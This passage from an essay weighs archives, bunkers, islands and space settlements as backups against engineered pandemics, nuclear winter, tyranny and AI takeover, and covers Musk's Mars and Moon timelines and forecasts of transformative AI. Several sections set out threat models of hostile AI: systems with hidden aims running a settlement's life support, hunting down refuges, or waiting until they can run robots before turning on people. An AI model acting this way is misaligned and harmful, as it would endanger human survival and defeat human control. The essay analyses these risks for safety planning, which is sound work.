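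The other case is a pathogen that someone designs to kill all humans. The attackers would still have to make a special effort to infect more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples, who live in remote places and don't need industry. But those peoples might never rebuild an industrial society. The historian Joel Mokyr argues that modern technology grew out of unusual cultural conditions in Europe and might otherwise never have appeared. If so, people in a refuge might be the only ones likely to recreate it, and Beckstead thinks this may be the most plausible case for building a refuge.

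Many existing places already provide part of the protection a backup civilisation would offer. Switzerland has blast shelters for nearly its whole population, with about four and a half months of food. In 2014 the United States had 59 nuclear submarines, each able to keep a crew of more than 100 under water for over 90 days.

A refuge could help some people survive a famine after a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption because nobody outside could take its food, even though its stores would be a tiny share of what remained in the world. If there were only enough food to keep one person in ten alive until the harvests recovered, sharing it equally would leave everyone to starve. A hidden refuge would avoid this by keeping its food for its own members, but so would an armed group that seized a grain store. If society collapsed, a refuge might also help by having food, tools and skilled people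 in one place, already used to working together.

Beckstead guessed that other work would do more good, such as preventing pandemics and nuclear war, or testing ways to expand food production quickly in a crisis. But he considered only one disaster at a time, because several independent catastrophes are very unlikely to coincide. In the years before transformative AI, though, they might not be independent. A war over AI could lead to a nuclear winter and the release of a pathogen within the same few weeks, and the combination might kill people who could have survived either one alone.

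### Unforeseen disasters and the case for dedicated refuges

The philosopher Karim Jebari worries most about disasters that nobody has thought of. In *Existential Risks* (2014), he borrows a method from engineers, who know that a complicated system can fail in ways they haven't predicted, so they add several barriers, each of which should prevent disaster even if the others fail. An underground refuge would be one such barrier for humanity.

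His refuge would hold about 150 people, most of them of childbearing age. The government would draft them at random, as American courts draft jurors, and replace them every year or so. New arrivals would spend at least a few weeks in quarantine. This rotation matters because the first people to flee to an empty shelter could bring in a microbe with a long incubation period. The refuge would grow its own food, run on a small nuclear reactor and support its people for at least a few decades.

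Beckstead replied that the known disasters fail his test for fairly general reasons, so the unknown ones probably would too. This is a sensible starting assumption, but he based it on fewer than twenty scenarios, several of them highly speculative, so it is a better reason to expect little from a refuge than to expect nothing.

Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, are more optimistic. Their "gold standard" is surface-independence, complete isolation from the Earth's surface, whether underground, under water or in space. Such a bunker would have to make food without sunlight, perhaps by chemical synthesis, and get rid of its waste heat through groundwater or ice. Some of the qualities they look for conflict. For example, secrecy keeps desperate outsiders away, but people who aren't already inside must be able to reach the refuge.

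Good engineering improves a refuge's own chances, but it doesn't answer Beckstead's objection that enough people would usually survive elsewhere. Beckstead thought only a narrow range of severity would make a refuge necessary without destroying it too. In *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Turchin and Green try to answer this by pointing out that the worst disasters are also the rarest, so even a narrow range could contain a large share of the ones that matter.

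Suppose, for illustration, that each step up a scale of severity halves the chance of a disaster at least that bad, and that a refuge can withstand disasters three steps worse than people outside can. Of the disasters that would kill everyone outside, only (1/2)³, or one in eight, would also destroy the refuge, so it would survive the other 87.5%.

Hostile AI doesn't fit on this scale because it differs in kind from milder disasters. It could search for survivors, so stronger protection might make no difference. On Ord's estimates, AI accounts for about 60% of the existential risk this century. If a refuge survived 87.5% of the other disasters and none of those caused by AI, it would survive only 35% overall. Turchin and Green's argument is therefore strong for pandemics and wars but weak for AI, the danger that many people fear most.

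### Archives, bunkers, islands and space settlements compared

The table applies the three conditions to four catastrophes, assuming that each backup is finished and works without outside help. That assumption is by far the largest for a space settlement.

| Catastrophe | Archive | Bunker | Island | Space settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | Helps survivors rebuild, but protects nobody | Strong if healthy people are already inside | Strong if it closes its borders in time | Strong, because the journey acts as a quarantine |
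| Nuclear winter | Helps survivors rebuild, especially if it holds seeds | Good against fallout, but food may run out | Strong if it can feed itself and do without imports | Strong |
| AI takeover | Little use if nobody is free to use it | Weak once the AI looks for it | Weak, unless the AI ignores it | Weak, because the AI could follow or already be there |
| Permanent tyranny | May preserve forbidden knowledge if it stays hidden | Weak, because its people have nowhere to go | Weak, unless it can defend itself | Possible if the settlement is truly independent |

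How useful an archive is depends on how many people survive to use it. In a passage that Beckstead quotes, the economist Robin Hanson writes that a hundred survivors couldn't run an industrial society and perhaps couldn't farm, so most of today's machines and books would be useless to them. He would rather stock a refuge with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers. A group of 150 people growing by 1% a year would take nearly 900 years to reach a million. An archive is therefore most valuable after a collapse that leaves millions alive, or if it can last for many centuries.

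This also applies to Musk's December 2026 proposal to store a copy of human knowledge away from Earth, as reported by Antipov (2026) in *Резервная копия цивилизации. Маск предложил сохранить знания человечества за пределами Земли*. The Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ (2026), in *Маск назвал угрозы, способные уничтожить человечество*, reported that he had named natural disasters, world war and uncontrolled AI as the threats to humanity. A copy on the Moon could outlast a war on Earth, but survivors without rockets would need some way to read it from the ground. It would do very little against uncontrolled AI, which would presumably have the same knowledge already.

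#### Pandemics

Islands have the best record against pandemics. Turchin and Green note that New Caledonia and American Samoa had no deaths from the 1918 influenza because they quarantined effectively. But a refuge may not have to be an island. Baum and Adams (2023), in *Pandemic Refuges*, studied China and Western Australia, which largely kept COVID-19 out for two years. The Society for Risk Analysis, in *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022), took this as a sign that refuges can work without being remote or exotic.

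COVID-19 was a mild test, though. Both places could still buy fuel, medicines and spare parts from the rest of the world, which they couldn't do if most people elsewhere were dead. An engineered pathogen might also spread for weeks before anyone noticed it. If one traveller in 10,000 is infected and 5,000 arrive before the borders close, the chance that none of them is infected is 0.9999^5000, or about 61%. With 50,000 arrivals it is less than 1%.

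The calculation favours places that hardly anyone visits. Turchin and Green's preferred example is Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean, about 3,000 kilometres from Réunion. It has no airport, and the return voyage takes 28 days. About 45 people live at its research station, and the main island has fresh water, edible plants and about 3,000 sheep. But there are no large trees for building ships, so survivors might never be able to leave. Migrating birds could also bring some diseases.

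Tiny islands are better at surviving because they take in fewer travellers, but larger ones can do far more to rebuild afterwards, which is a good reason to have both. In 2020 the New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson ranked 20 island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics, and put Australia first, followed by New Zealand and Iceland. Turchin and Green think New Zealand could maintain at least mid-20th-century technology by itself and, if it alone survived, repopulate the Earth within several centuries.

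#### Nuclear winter

Beckstead cites a 1979 US government report estimating that an all-out nuclear war would kill 35–77% of Americans and 20–40% of Russians within 30 days. That would leave many people alive in both countries, and far more elsewhere. But smoke high in the atmosphere could block sunlight for years, and most of the deaths might come from hunger.

Boyd and Wilson later looked for island nations that could feed themselves through a severe nuclear winter. They judged Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu the most resilient. They examined New Zealand closely and found that its main weakness was its reliance on imported fuel and on many essential parts it can't make. Without these imports, society might break down even though the farms could feed everyone.

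These results partly support Beckstead's objection, because a bunker with 150 people would add very little if tens of millions of people in Australia and New Zealand kept civilisation going. But they also show that humanity already has a partial backup for this catastrophe and could improve it. Turchin and Green suggest storing seeds, books and data on the best islands, which would cost much less than building a new refuge. Fuel reserves and the means to make spare parts would probably help New Zealand even more.

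#### Permanent tyranny

A world dictatorship fails the first condition because it needn't destroy civilisation. It also fails the third, since the regime would control the land outside. Beckstead left totalitarian rule out of his analysis partly because he thought refuges would do little against it. People could hide in a bunker for a while, but they would eventually come out under the same regime.

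A distant settlement might stay free if it could defend itself and didn't need supplies. The investor Peter Thiel says Mars was once meant to be a political alternative to societies on Earth. But according to UnHerd (2025), he also says Musk came to believe in 2024 that the American government and its "woke AI" would follow the settlers there. A settlement could also produce a tyranny of its own, because whoever controls the air supply of a sealed city has unusual power over its residents.

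### Would Mars be safe from a hostile AI?

In July 2026 Musk argued that a settlement on Mars would greatly reduce the risk of human extinction, even from dangers that begin on Earth. The Russian technology site iXBT reported his reasons in *Огромное расстояние до Марса = карантин от пандемии, защита от цифрового вируса* (2026). The journey of about six months would serve as a long quarantine against a pandemic. Signals take roughly 4 to 20 minutes to reach Mars, and Musk said this delay might make it possible to stop a computer virus or an AI attack. He didn't claim that Mars would remove every risk, and he said that exploration inspired him more than safety did.

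The quarantine argument is sound as long as nobody leaves for Mars with an infection that stays hidden for more than six months. The argument about signal delay is much weaker. A warning travels no faster than an attack, so the settlers' time to react depends entirely on how early someone on Earth notices the danger. Suppose people on Earth discover a hostile AI at noon and warn Mars at once, and the AI transmits its attack at one o'clock. Mars gets the warning an hour before the attack, whether the planets are 4 or 20 light minutes apart. If the AI transmits first, the warning comes too late at either distance.

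Distance prevents an attacker on Earth from working inside a Martian computer in real time, since ten exchanges of messages would take between 80 minutes and nearly 7 hours. The delay would slow a human intruder, but an AI could send software that makes its own decisions after it arrives. The Martian settlement could defend itself by refusing all data from Earth, but it would have to do so before the attack. It would then lose every repair, medical discovery and security update from Earth.

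The hostile AI might also be on Mars from the start. Settlers would need computers to manage their air, water and power, and they would probably bring the best systems available. If those systems had hidden aims, neither distance nor quarantine would protect them. Mars may well be worse than an island for this danger, because a person on Earth can leave a building that a computer controls, but a settler on Mars would die outside.

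An AI that had taken over the Earth could send machines as well as signals. The settlers might see the machines coming during the six-month journey, but they would then have to defeat an enemy that controlled the industry of a whole planet. Turchin and Green say that even a ship bound for another star couldn't outrun a dangerous AI.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, reportedly raised this problem with Musk. According to a New York Times account repeated by Gizmodo, Musk showed Hassabis around SpaceX after they met at a conference in 2012. Musk described Mars as an escape from dangers on Earth. Hassabis answered that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people there and destroy them too. Musk had no reply, and soon afterwards he invested in DeepMind.

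In Thiel's slightly different version, the two men were discussing whose project was the most important in the world, and Musk "went quiet" when Hassabis said that his AI would be able to follow Musk to Mars. Both versions are second-hand. Thiel connects the conversation with Musk's turn to politics in 2024, while the New York Times connects it with the investment more than ten years earlier. Both include the objection that AI could follow people to Mars, which signal delay doesn't answer.

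A remote group's best hope of surviving a hostile AI is to be left alone. Turchin and Green suggest that hunting down small, distant groups might take the AI more effort than it was worth, as long as those groups posed no threat, but they add that the AI's judgement could change over time. An AI that kept expanding to gather resources, as McAleese feared, would eventually have a use for the group's land, even if it had no reason to target the people.

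An AI would also find a Mars settlement harder to ignore than a fishing village. To survive without Earth, the settlement would need factories, rockets and advanced computers, and with those it could one day build a rival AI. A few hundred islanders with canoes might live for a long time because they could do nothing to interfere. But they would survive only as long as the AI allowed it, and they could never rebuild a civilisation. Ord would still count this outcome as an existential catastrophe.

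### AI disasters that leave no hostile AI

A refuge would be much more useful if AI caused the disaster but no hostile AI remained active afterwards. For example, a terrorist group might use an AI model to design a pathogen, or two states might fight a nuclear war because each feared the other's AI. The survivors would face a pandemic or a nuclear winter, and the same backups would work as in the table above.

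Turchin and Green also describe how a large army of drones might receive a wrong command or catch a computer virus and start attacking everyone. People on a remote island without robots could wait until the drones ran out of fuel, batteries or ammunition. This works only if the drones can't repair or resupply themselves. If they can, the island faces something close to an AI takeover.

An AI could also do enormous damage and then fail because nobody was left to maintain its power stations and data centres. This might be especially likely with an early system that acted before it could control robots well enough to manage without people. A more capable AI would probably foresee the problem and wait. A refuge may therefore protect people better from early systems in the years before a singularity than from the superintelligence that might follow.

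Deliberate planning by an AI would make even an ordinary pandemic harder to survive. A group with AI help might release several pathogens at once, or look for refuges whose locations are public. Building several separate refuges and keeping their locations secret would help. The people inside would also find it hard to tell whether it was safe to come out. Radio silence could mean that the hostile AI had stopped working, or that it was still running and had no reason to transmit.

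Nobody has a good estimate of how many AI catastrophes would leave no active AI. Suppose that AI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, that one in five of those catastrophes leaves no active AI, and that a refuge would save humanity in half of those cases. The refuge would then reduce the risk from AI from 10% to 9%. That would be a large benefit from a single project, but most of the risk would remain.

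### Mars or a refuge on Earth?

The choice between Mars and the Earth as a refuge depends on how Mars compares with the Earth after a catastrophe. Even in a nuclear winter, the Earth would have breathable air, liquid water and normal gravity. Turchin and Green conclude that adequate shelters on Earth would protect people from most catastrophes they could survive on the Moon or Mars. Their exceptions are a very large asteroid impact, irreversible extreme warming, and a long period in which many lethal diseases remain active in the environment. The mirror bacteria that some biologists fear might fall under the last exception, because they could persist in soil and water long after a bunker's supplies ran out.

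In *Space Colonization and Existential Risk*, the philosopher Joseph Gottlieb (2019) defends settling Mars against Ian Stoner's objections. By Gottlieb's account, Stoner argues that a Mars colony would protect only against large external threats to the Earth, such as an asteroid, because settlers would take war and environmental destruction with them. Stoner also doubts that an asteroid could wipe out humanity, suggesting that the dinosaurs died because they lacked protection from the cold, which people would have.

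Gottlieb replies that a nuclear war on Earth needn't also break out on Mars, and that distance would protect the colony from a pandemic as well. He thinks the colony should be compared with a huge series of bunkers that hold supplies for thousands of years, which makes the choice less easy. Mars could also be a stepping stone to better places, for example if settlers turned its ice into rocket fuel.

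But very few disasters would require bunkers to last for thousands of years. A nuclear winter or a pandemic might require shelter for a few years or decades, and people on a fertile island could grow food for as long as they needed to. Gottlieb's comparison is fair only if the Earth's surface stays deadly more or less permanently.

In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Ćirković gives a traditional figure of about 1 in 100 million per year for an asteroid impact that would cause human extinction, or about one in a million over the next century. He is considering the whole time for which the Earth will remain habitable, and over hundreds of millions of years such an impact becomes likely. This is a strong case for leaving the planet eventually, but for this risk it hardly matters whether people leave in this century or the next.

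Jebari also points out that Mars's gravity, only about a third of the Earth's, may or may not harm colonists. Astronauts who spend much shorter periods in near-weightlessness lose bone and muscle, and nobody has studied how children would develop in Martian gravity. If pregnancies failed or children grew up weak, the settlement would die out within a lifetime, however well its machines worked.

Turchin and Green propose testing whether people can build a self-sustaining settlement on Devon Island in the Canadian Arctic, where researchers already run a simulated Mars base on a cold, dry plateau for part of the year. If people can't do it there, with air to breathe and a town 165 kilometres away, they can't do it on Mars. If they succeed, the practice will help a later mission, and the base itself could serve as a refuge.

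Mars does have one lasting advantage, because a colony there would be less likely to fail for the same reason as a refuge on Earth. Jebari's engineers want this kind of independence between barriers, and two bunkers on one planet share an atmosphere. A mature Mars colony would therefore be a better extra barrier than a tenth bunker. But a colony isn't independent while it still needs supplies from Earth, and reaching independence could take decades. For catastrophes in the next ten or twenty years, refuges on Earth are the better protection.

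### Dangers that a backup could add

A refuge for powerful people could make them less careful about everyone else. In the earlier example of a preventive attack, the leader expected the attack to avoid a loss of 20 but cause a loss of 30, so the leader held back. If a deep bunker reduced the leader's own expected loss from the attack to 15, attacking would look worthwhile to the leader, although it would be just as bad for the public. Wealthy people who own shelters in New Zealand may similarly have less reason to support safety rules that would cost them money.

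There is little evidence on how strong this effect is. Switzerland built shelters for nearly all its citizens without becoming noticeably more willing to risk a war. That may be because the shelters protect ordinary people as well as leaders, or because Switzerland has no nuclear weapons. Jebari's random draft would reduce the problem, since no minister or billionaire could count on being inside during a disaster.

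Refuges also compete for money and attention with work to prevent disasters. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) discussed the complaint that seeking safety in space would distract people from cleaning up the Earth. He dismissed it as probably "beyond logical debate", and later added that anyone who relied on the kindness of nature was ignoring modern science. Neither reply addresses the practical problem that a space programme and a pandemic warning system may need the same scientists and public budget, and that the warning system could save lives much sooner.

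Vinge took the danger of cheap access to space more seriously. He considered self-sufficient settlements in space humanity's best hope for long-term survival, and he wanted the cost of reaching orbit to fall at least tenfold from $5,000–10,000 per kilogram. But he conceded that cheap access "is very close to having a WMD capability", meaning weapons of mass destruction. He accepted this short-term risk, which he hoped would be small, in return for greater safety later. He strongly disapproved of a military arms race but thought it might be the most likely way for launch costs to fall.

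The danger depends more on what the cargo is than on how much it weighs. A tonne of metal in low orbit moves at nearly 8 kilometres a second and carries about as much energy as 7 or 8 tonnes of TNT, far less than a nuclear bomb. But a rocket that can deliver supplies cheaply can also deliver warheads. People who could move asteroids would have a much larger weapon. A rocky asteroid 100 metres across, arriving at 20 kilometres a second, would release roughly as much energy as 60 megatons of TNT. Reaching orbit cheaply would be only the first step towards such an attack, so this danger is more distant than that of warheads.

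Finally, separate worlds might go to war with each other. The philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2018 that settlers in space would develop into many species with their own cultures and politics. With no common government to keep order, these civilisations would either be at war or live in permanent fear of one another. Torres therefore expects space settlement to cause enormous suffering. The political scientist Daniel Deudney is similarly pessimistic in *Dark Skies* (2020), but he worries more about the solar system, where rival worlds could use asteroids as weapons.

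Ćirković replies to Torres that aggression is a product of natural selection, and that descendants who had left biology behind would probably be more peaceful. He also thinks interstellar war would make little sense, because an attacking fleet would have to cross enormous distances to reach a well-prepared defender, while billions of undefended stars offered the same resources. He also argues that if diversity leads to war, Torres's reasoning would justify suppressing diversity on Earth too, where enemies can reach each other far more easily.

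The claim about peaceful descendants is speculative, because future beings could have new reasons to fight. His point about distance is stronger, but it applies much better to other stars than to Mars. Ćirković calls the idea that a Mars colony would lead to deadly conflict unsupported and naive, because messages take only minutes and the two societies could stay in close contact. But close contact hasn't prevented wars on Earth, and ships could cross between the planets in about six months. A colony that still needed supply ships would have strong reason not to fight the planet that sent them, so war between the planets would become a serious danger only once Mars was independent enough to be a working backup.

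## How long would each kind of backup take to build?

The lead time runs until a backup can do without outside help, not just until the bunker is built or the first rocket lands. By that standard, an archive on Earth takes about two years, a stocked shelter up to five, and a refuge whose people could rebuild a society probably about ten. A city in space would take decades and, judging by SpaceX's record so far, could take more than sixty years.

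### Archives

Norway built the Svalbard Global Seed Vault inside an Arctic mountain in less than two years, for about $9 million, and opened it in 2008. It keeps more than a million crop seed samples at −18°C as backups of collections elsewhere. The company Piql runs the Arctic World Archive in a disused coal mine nearby, where it stores data on photographic film. The software host GitHub put 21 terabytes of code there in 2020. Piql says the film will last for centuries, though nobody can confirm this yet.

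Both stores still depend on outside people or technology. The seed vault's cooling needs electricity. If the cooling failed, the frozen ground would keep the seeds below zero, but they would age faster. Even at the right temperature, seeds eventually die, so somebody has to grow fresh ones. The film needs no power, and anyone with a lens can read the pages of plain text on it, but most of the code is stored in a form that only a computer can decode.

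Musk's plan for an archive beyond the Earth is at a much earlier stage. He put it forward in the first episode of the interview series *God Coded*, released on 1 December 2026, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk quiere construir una “biblioteca” fuera de la Tierra*. He wants copies of as much human knowledge as possible on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space. Infobae reported that he proposed engraving stone or other tough materials with lasers, so that readers would need no electricity or network. He didn't say what the archive would contain. It has no launch date or budget, and SpaceX has no official mission to carry it.

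A small archive that could fit on a commercial lander might take two or three years, since texts have already been sent into space this way or on rockets. Musk's car, which SpaceX launched in 2018, carries a copy of Isaac Asimov's novel *Foundation* engraved on glass, as Entrevue noted. In 2019 the Israeli lander Beresheet took a library of about 30 million pages to the Moon on thin nickel discs, but crashed on arrival. Such an archive would be expensive for its size. The American company Astrobotic has advertised delivery to the Moon's surface at $1.2 million a kilogram, so delivering 100 kilograms of engraved stone would cost $120 million, about thirteen times what Norway paid to build the seed vault.

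No archive can supply people who are able to use it. When the war in Syria cut scientists off from an important seed collection near Aleppo, they took spare samples out of the Svalbard vault in 2015 and grew them in Lebanon and Morocco. The recovery worked because trained people, working farms and air transport were still available.

After Rome fell, Europeans lacked the money, trade and large organised workforce needed to build aqueducts more than the written instructions. A handbook by the Roman architect Vitruvius, which covers aqueducts, survived in monasteries throughout the 500 years that Musk says Europe spent "stuck in the mud". Musk, who compares the danger to the fall of Rome, says Europe was stuck because people had forgotten how to build aqueducts.

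Some knowledge is also never written down. In the 2000s American engineers tried to make Fogbank, a secret material for nuclear warheads that the country had stopped producing in 1989. Few records remained and most of the experts had retired. The new team reconstructed the old process, but the product was poor because the original had depended on an impurity in one ingredient that nobody had known was important. A rich country with working laboratories needed years to recover one material after two decades, so survivors of a collapse would need much more than a good library.

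### Shelters and refuges on Earth

Governments have built bunkers mainly to keep themselves running during a nuclear war. Engineers began excavating the American command centre inside Cheyenne Mountain in 1961, and it was fully operational by 1966. It cost about $142 million, more than $1 billion in today's money. Five years is therefore a reasonable estimate for building a large, hardened bunker when a government is in a hurry and can pay.

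Most such bunkers were poorly suited to restarting a society. Britain's held three months of food at their peak. Mount Weather, a bunker in Virginia for senior American officials, was at first all-male. Governments also get rid of bunkers when they become less afraid of the threat, and Britain's sold most of its own between 1998 and 2004.

Private companies sell something similar. In the early 2010s the American firm Vivos estimated that a shelter for 1,000 people would cost $6 million to $20 million, and charged $50,000 for a place. A competitor, Radius Engineering, advertised shelters that would protect people for six months to five years, at $17,000 to $80,000 per person. These figures come from the sellers, and the shelters have not been tested in a catastrophe.

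In 2022 a small group in the effective altruism movement planned a more ambitious refuge to protect people from a wide range of disasters other than attack by an intelligent enemy. Three people worked on it part-time. They had a provisional plan and some potentially interested funders, but were still looking for a project leader and an engineer to work out the design in detail. That November the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and the movement lost one of its largest new sources of money. Nobody seems to have opened a refuge of that kind since.

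Smaller shelters are closer to being available. The start-up Fønix offers one meant to keep out pathogens, and its founder, Ulrik Horn, expects AI to be able to create mirror bacteria within five to ten years. Holistic News' *Are They Warning Us, or Selling Fear?*, which draws on reporting by Business Insider, gives a price of $39,000 and says the company planned its first deliveries for 2026. The protection is so far only the company's claim, and Horn profits if people share his fears, though he may still be right. An AI researcher in the same article wants a room with high-quality air filters and three years of food, which he could probably have within a year.

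#### Years of food and decades of independence

Food is a smaller obstacle than it seems. A person who eats 2,500 kilocalories a day needs about 230 kilograms of dry food a year. For 150 people, the number Jebari proposed for a refuge, ten years of food comes to about 340 tonnes. At $1,000 a tonne, this would cost $340,000, excluding packing and storage. Sealed dry grain can keep for decades.

Growing food underground is much harder. The same diet supplies an average of about 121 watts. If 1% of the lamps' electricity ends up as food energy, each person needs about 12 kilowatts, and 150 people need 1.8 megawatts, day and night. Diesel generators would burn roughly four million litres of fuel a year to supply it. This is why Jebari wanted a nuclear reactor, which would need trained staff and its own spare parts.

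A good test of such a refuge would be to close it for two years, then see whether the residents could come out and feed themselves from the land with only the seeds and tools stored inside. Governments never designed their bunkers to pass that test. The first refuge that could pass it could plausibly take about ten years, with five for construction and several more to install a reactor, train people and correct mistakes. The price of Cheyenne Mountain suggests it would cost several hundred million dollars or more.

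Islands start with large advantages. New Zealand, for example, already has farms, hospitals and about five million people. Boyd and Wilson found that its weakness is its reliance on imported fuel and parts. Its only oil refinery closed in 2022, after they began their work, which made the country less independent in one respect. Reserves of fuel, medicines and machine parts might take one to three years to build up. Replacing the imports with local production would take longer, perhaps ten years for the most important goods. A full test would require a year without foreign trade, which no government would impose on its voters, so planners would have to test one industry or district at a time.

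### A city that could lose its supply ships

According to Business Today, Musk told the German politician Alice Weidel that the critical threshold is the point at which Mars can keep growing "even if resupply ships from Earth stops". He thinks this would take about a million people and a million tonnes of cargo.

If each ship landed 100 tonnes, delivering a million tonnes would take 10,000 landings. Ships can leave for Mars only every 26 months, which gives about nine opportunities in twenty years, so around 1,100 cargo ships would have to go each time. Each would also have to refuel in orbit. If that took ten tanker flights per ship, the whole effort would need 110,000 launches, or about 15 a day for twenty years, not counting passenger ships. Delivering the cargo would cost $1 trillion at $1,000 a kilogram, or $100 billion at $100 a kilogram.

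SpaceX's prospectus of May 2026 gives no timeline for a Mars colony, but says that uncrewed cargo flights could start as early as 2028, according to *Elon Musk will get a billion shares of SpaceX* (Gioino, 2026). The prospectus offers Musk a billion shares if the company reaches a series of market values up to $7.5 trillion and Mars has a permanent colony of at least a million people. An earlier version of the filing warned investors that settlements on the Moon and Mars depend on unproven technologies and on the company's Starship rocket, according to Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). The warning shows which steps are still missing, but it doesn't prove that SpaceX privately expects to fail, because American law requires companies to list such risks and doing so protects them from lawsuits.

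Starship reached orbit in 2026, ten years after Musk presented his plans for the rocket, although Jones (2026), in *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old*, notes that it still has major capabilities to demonstrate before full missions to the Moon or Mars. On 14 November the launch tower's arms caught the upper stage for the first time as it returned from orbit. The booster blew up offshore on the same flight, and SpaceX hadn't yet shown that it could refuel a ship in orbit, according to The Vanguard USA's *SpaceX Catches Starship Upper Stage From Orbit on Flight 15*. Without refuelling, Starship can't take a heavy load to the Moon or Mars.

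#### The turn to the Moon

Musk wants to build a city on the Moon first mainly because SpaceX can learn faster there. Ships can leave for the Moon about every ten days and arrive in two, whereas the trip to Mars takes about six months. NDTV's *Moon Before Mars?* gives March 2027 as SpaceX's target for its first uncrewed Moon landing. That left only four months after the November flight to master refuelling. NASA plans to complete a permanent lunar base by 2032, according to Kovac's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*. Musk told investors in August 2026 that robotic factories on the Moon would come "faster than you think".

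A "self-growing" city could still depend on imports. A Moon base might make its own metal and solar panels but still have to import nitrogen and carbon, which crops need and which are scarce in lunar soil. Mars has both in its atmosphere. A base may therefore be quicker to build on the Moon than on Mars, but take longer to become self-sustaining.

SpaceX also has more profitable uses for its rocket. Doménech (2026), in *The dark side of Starship’s success*, writes that the company is prioritising its Starlink satellites and AI data centres in orbit over returning people to the Moon. Income from the satellites could eventually help pay for a settlement, but launching them leaves fewer flights available to build one.

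#### Air, food and the smallest workable population

The best-known attempt to seal people inside a working ecosystem was Biosphere 2 in Arizona, which cost at least $150 million. Eight people went in for two years in 1991. Within 16 months, microbes in the rich soil had reduced the oxygen in the air from 21% to about 14%, and the managers had to pump more in. A later experiment at Beihang University in Beijing went better. Eight volunteers lived in a sealed base called Lunar Palace 1, four at a time, for a total of 370 days in 2017 and 2018. The researchers reported that they had recycled about 98% of the materials.

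The missing 2% matters less on Mars, where settlers could in principle replace lost water and oxygen from the ice and the air. But the only machine that has made oxygen on Mars, a NASA experiment called MOXIE, produced 122 grams in total, enough for one person to breathe for about three and a half hours. Food production is further behind, as astronauts still rely entirely on food from Earth, according to the European Space Agency (cited in TRT World's *Mission impossible*).

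Estimates of the smallest workable population vary widely. The engineer Jean-Marc Salotti, in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* (2020), compared the hours of work needed for survival with the hours settlers have available. Larger groups save time by sharing tasks, and he found that 110 people could be enough. In 2014, the anthropologist Cameron Smith recommended between 14,000 and 44,000 people for a starship voyage lasting generations, so that the population would stay genetically healthy even after a disaster on board.

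Musk's figure of a million people is larger because he wants a whole industrial economy. A settlement of 110 people might grow food and repair pipes, but it couldn't make computer chips, medicines or new pressure suits, so it would last only as long as its stock of them. If the smallest workable number is close to 110, a Mars refuge might be possible decades before a Mars city, though it would be fragile and could do little to help anyone on Earth. Salotti's calculation depends on guesses about how much work each task takes on a planet where nobody has lived.

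### Announced dates and what happened

Musk has been giving dates for Mars missions since 2011, and TRT World and Dagens' *Musk pivots from Mars to the Moon in SpaceX’s latest vision* record many of them. He has missed every date that has passed, and no Starship had left for Mars by the end of 2026.

| Year of statement | What Musk or SpaceX expected | Outcome by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Reaching Mars within a decade | Missed |
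| 2016 | Cargo in 2022, people in 2024 | Missed |
| 2020 | An uncrewed ship in 2022, people by 2026 and perhaps by 2024 | Missed |
| 2022 | People in 2029 at the earliest | Still open |
| 2025 | An uncrewed ship by the end of 2026, with a 50% chance | Postponed |
| 2026 | Cargo from 2028 at the earliest, and work on a city in five to seven years | Still open |

Some of these were hopes more than promises, and in 2025 Musk gave himself even odds of meeting his target. The latest delay was partly a choice. SpaceX had planned to send five Starships to Mars in late 2026 but moved many of its engineers to the Moon lander under pressure from NASA, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by the Bulgarian newspaper Сега.

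We can still use the record to roughly correct Musk's schedule. In 2016 the first cargo flight was supposedly six years away, and in 2026 it was supposedly two years away, so ten years of work brought it four years closer. At that rate, the remaining two years would take five, and the first cargo ship would leave in about 2031. A city that is 25 years away on Musk's schedule (five years until work starts and twenty more to finish) would take about 62 years.

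Two dates are too few to support a reliable forecast. Progress may speed up now that Starship can reach orbit, and capable robots would help a great deal. But the hardest parts, such as landing heavy cargo on Mars and keeping people alive there, are still to come. Gioino reported in June that traders on the prediction market Kalshi gave SpaceX less than a 20% chance of sending people to Mars by 2030.

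### When forecasters expect transformative AI

Forecasters' dates range from 2028 to 2050, partly because they are forecasting different things.

| Forecaster | Event | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Metaculus | The first general AI system | October 2032 |
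| Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

The forecasting site Metaculus listed its two dates among its questions on AGI in July 2026. The earlier date is a poor guide to transformative AI, because a system can meet its conditions by passing a few tests, including a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The conditions for the later date also include a two-hour conversation in which judges try to identify the machine, and the ability to direct a robot that assembles a model car. A system could do all that before changing the economy much.

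The institute's figures come from its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) and apply only if such AI arrives this century. The median expert put the chance of that at 80%. The experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 40% (half of 80%), and their middle date without that condition is some years later.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives his own forecast alongside that of Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures. Ord's definition is the most relevant to a backup because he chose the point after which existing plans are likely to be badly disrupted. Both stress how uncertain they are. Ord's 80% range is 3 to 100 years, and Kokotajlo's is 2027 to some time after 2050. Kokotajlo thinks 2028 is the most likely single year, but he gives only a 27% chance that the AI will exist by then.

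The forecasts also change quickly. Within five years, the average on Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about 5. Kokotajlo has recently moved his middle date later, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI and long a sceptic of early dates, has moved his earlier. Erdil's date for the full automation of remote work was 2045. Since a forecast can shift by decades while a refuge is being built, no decision should depend on a small difference between two dates in the table.

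### What could be ready in 3, 10 and 30 years

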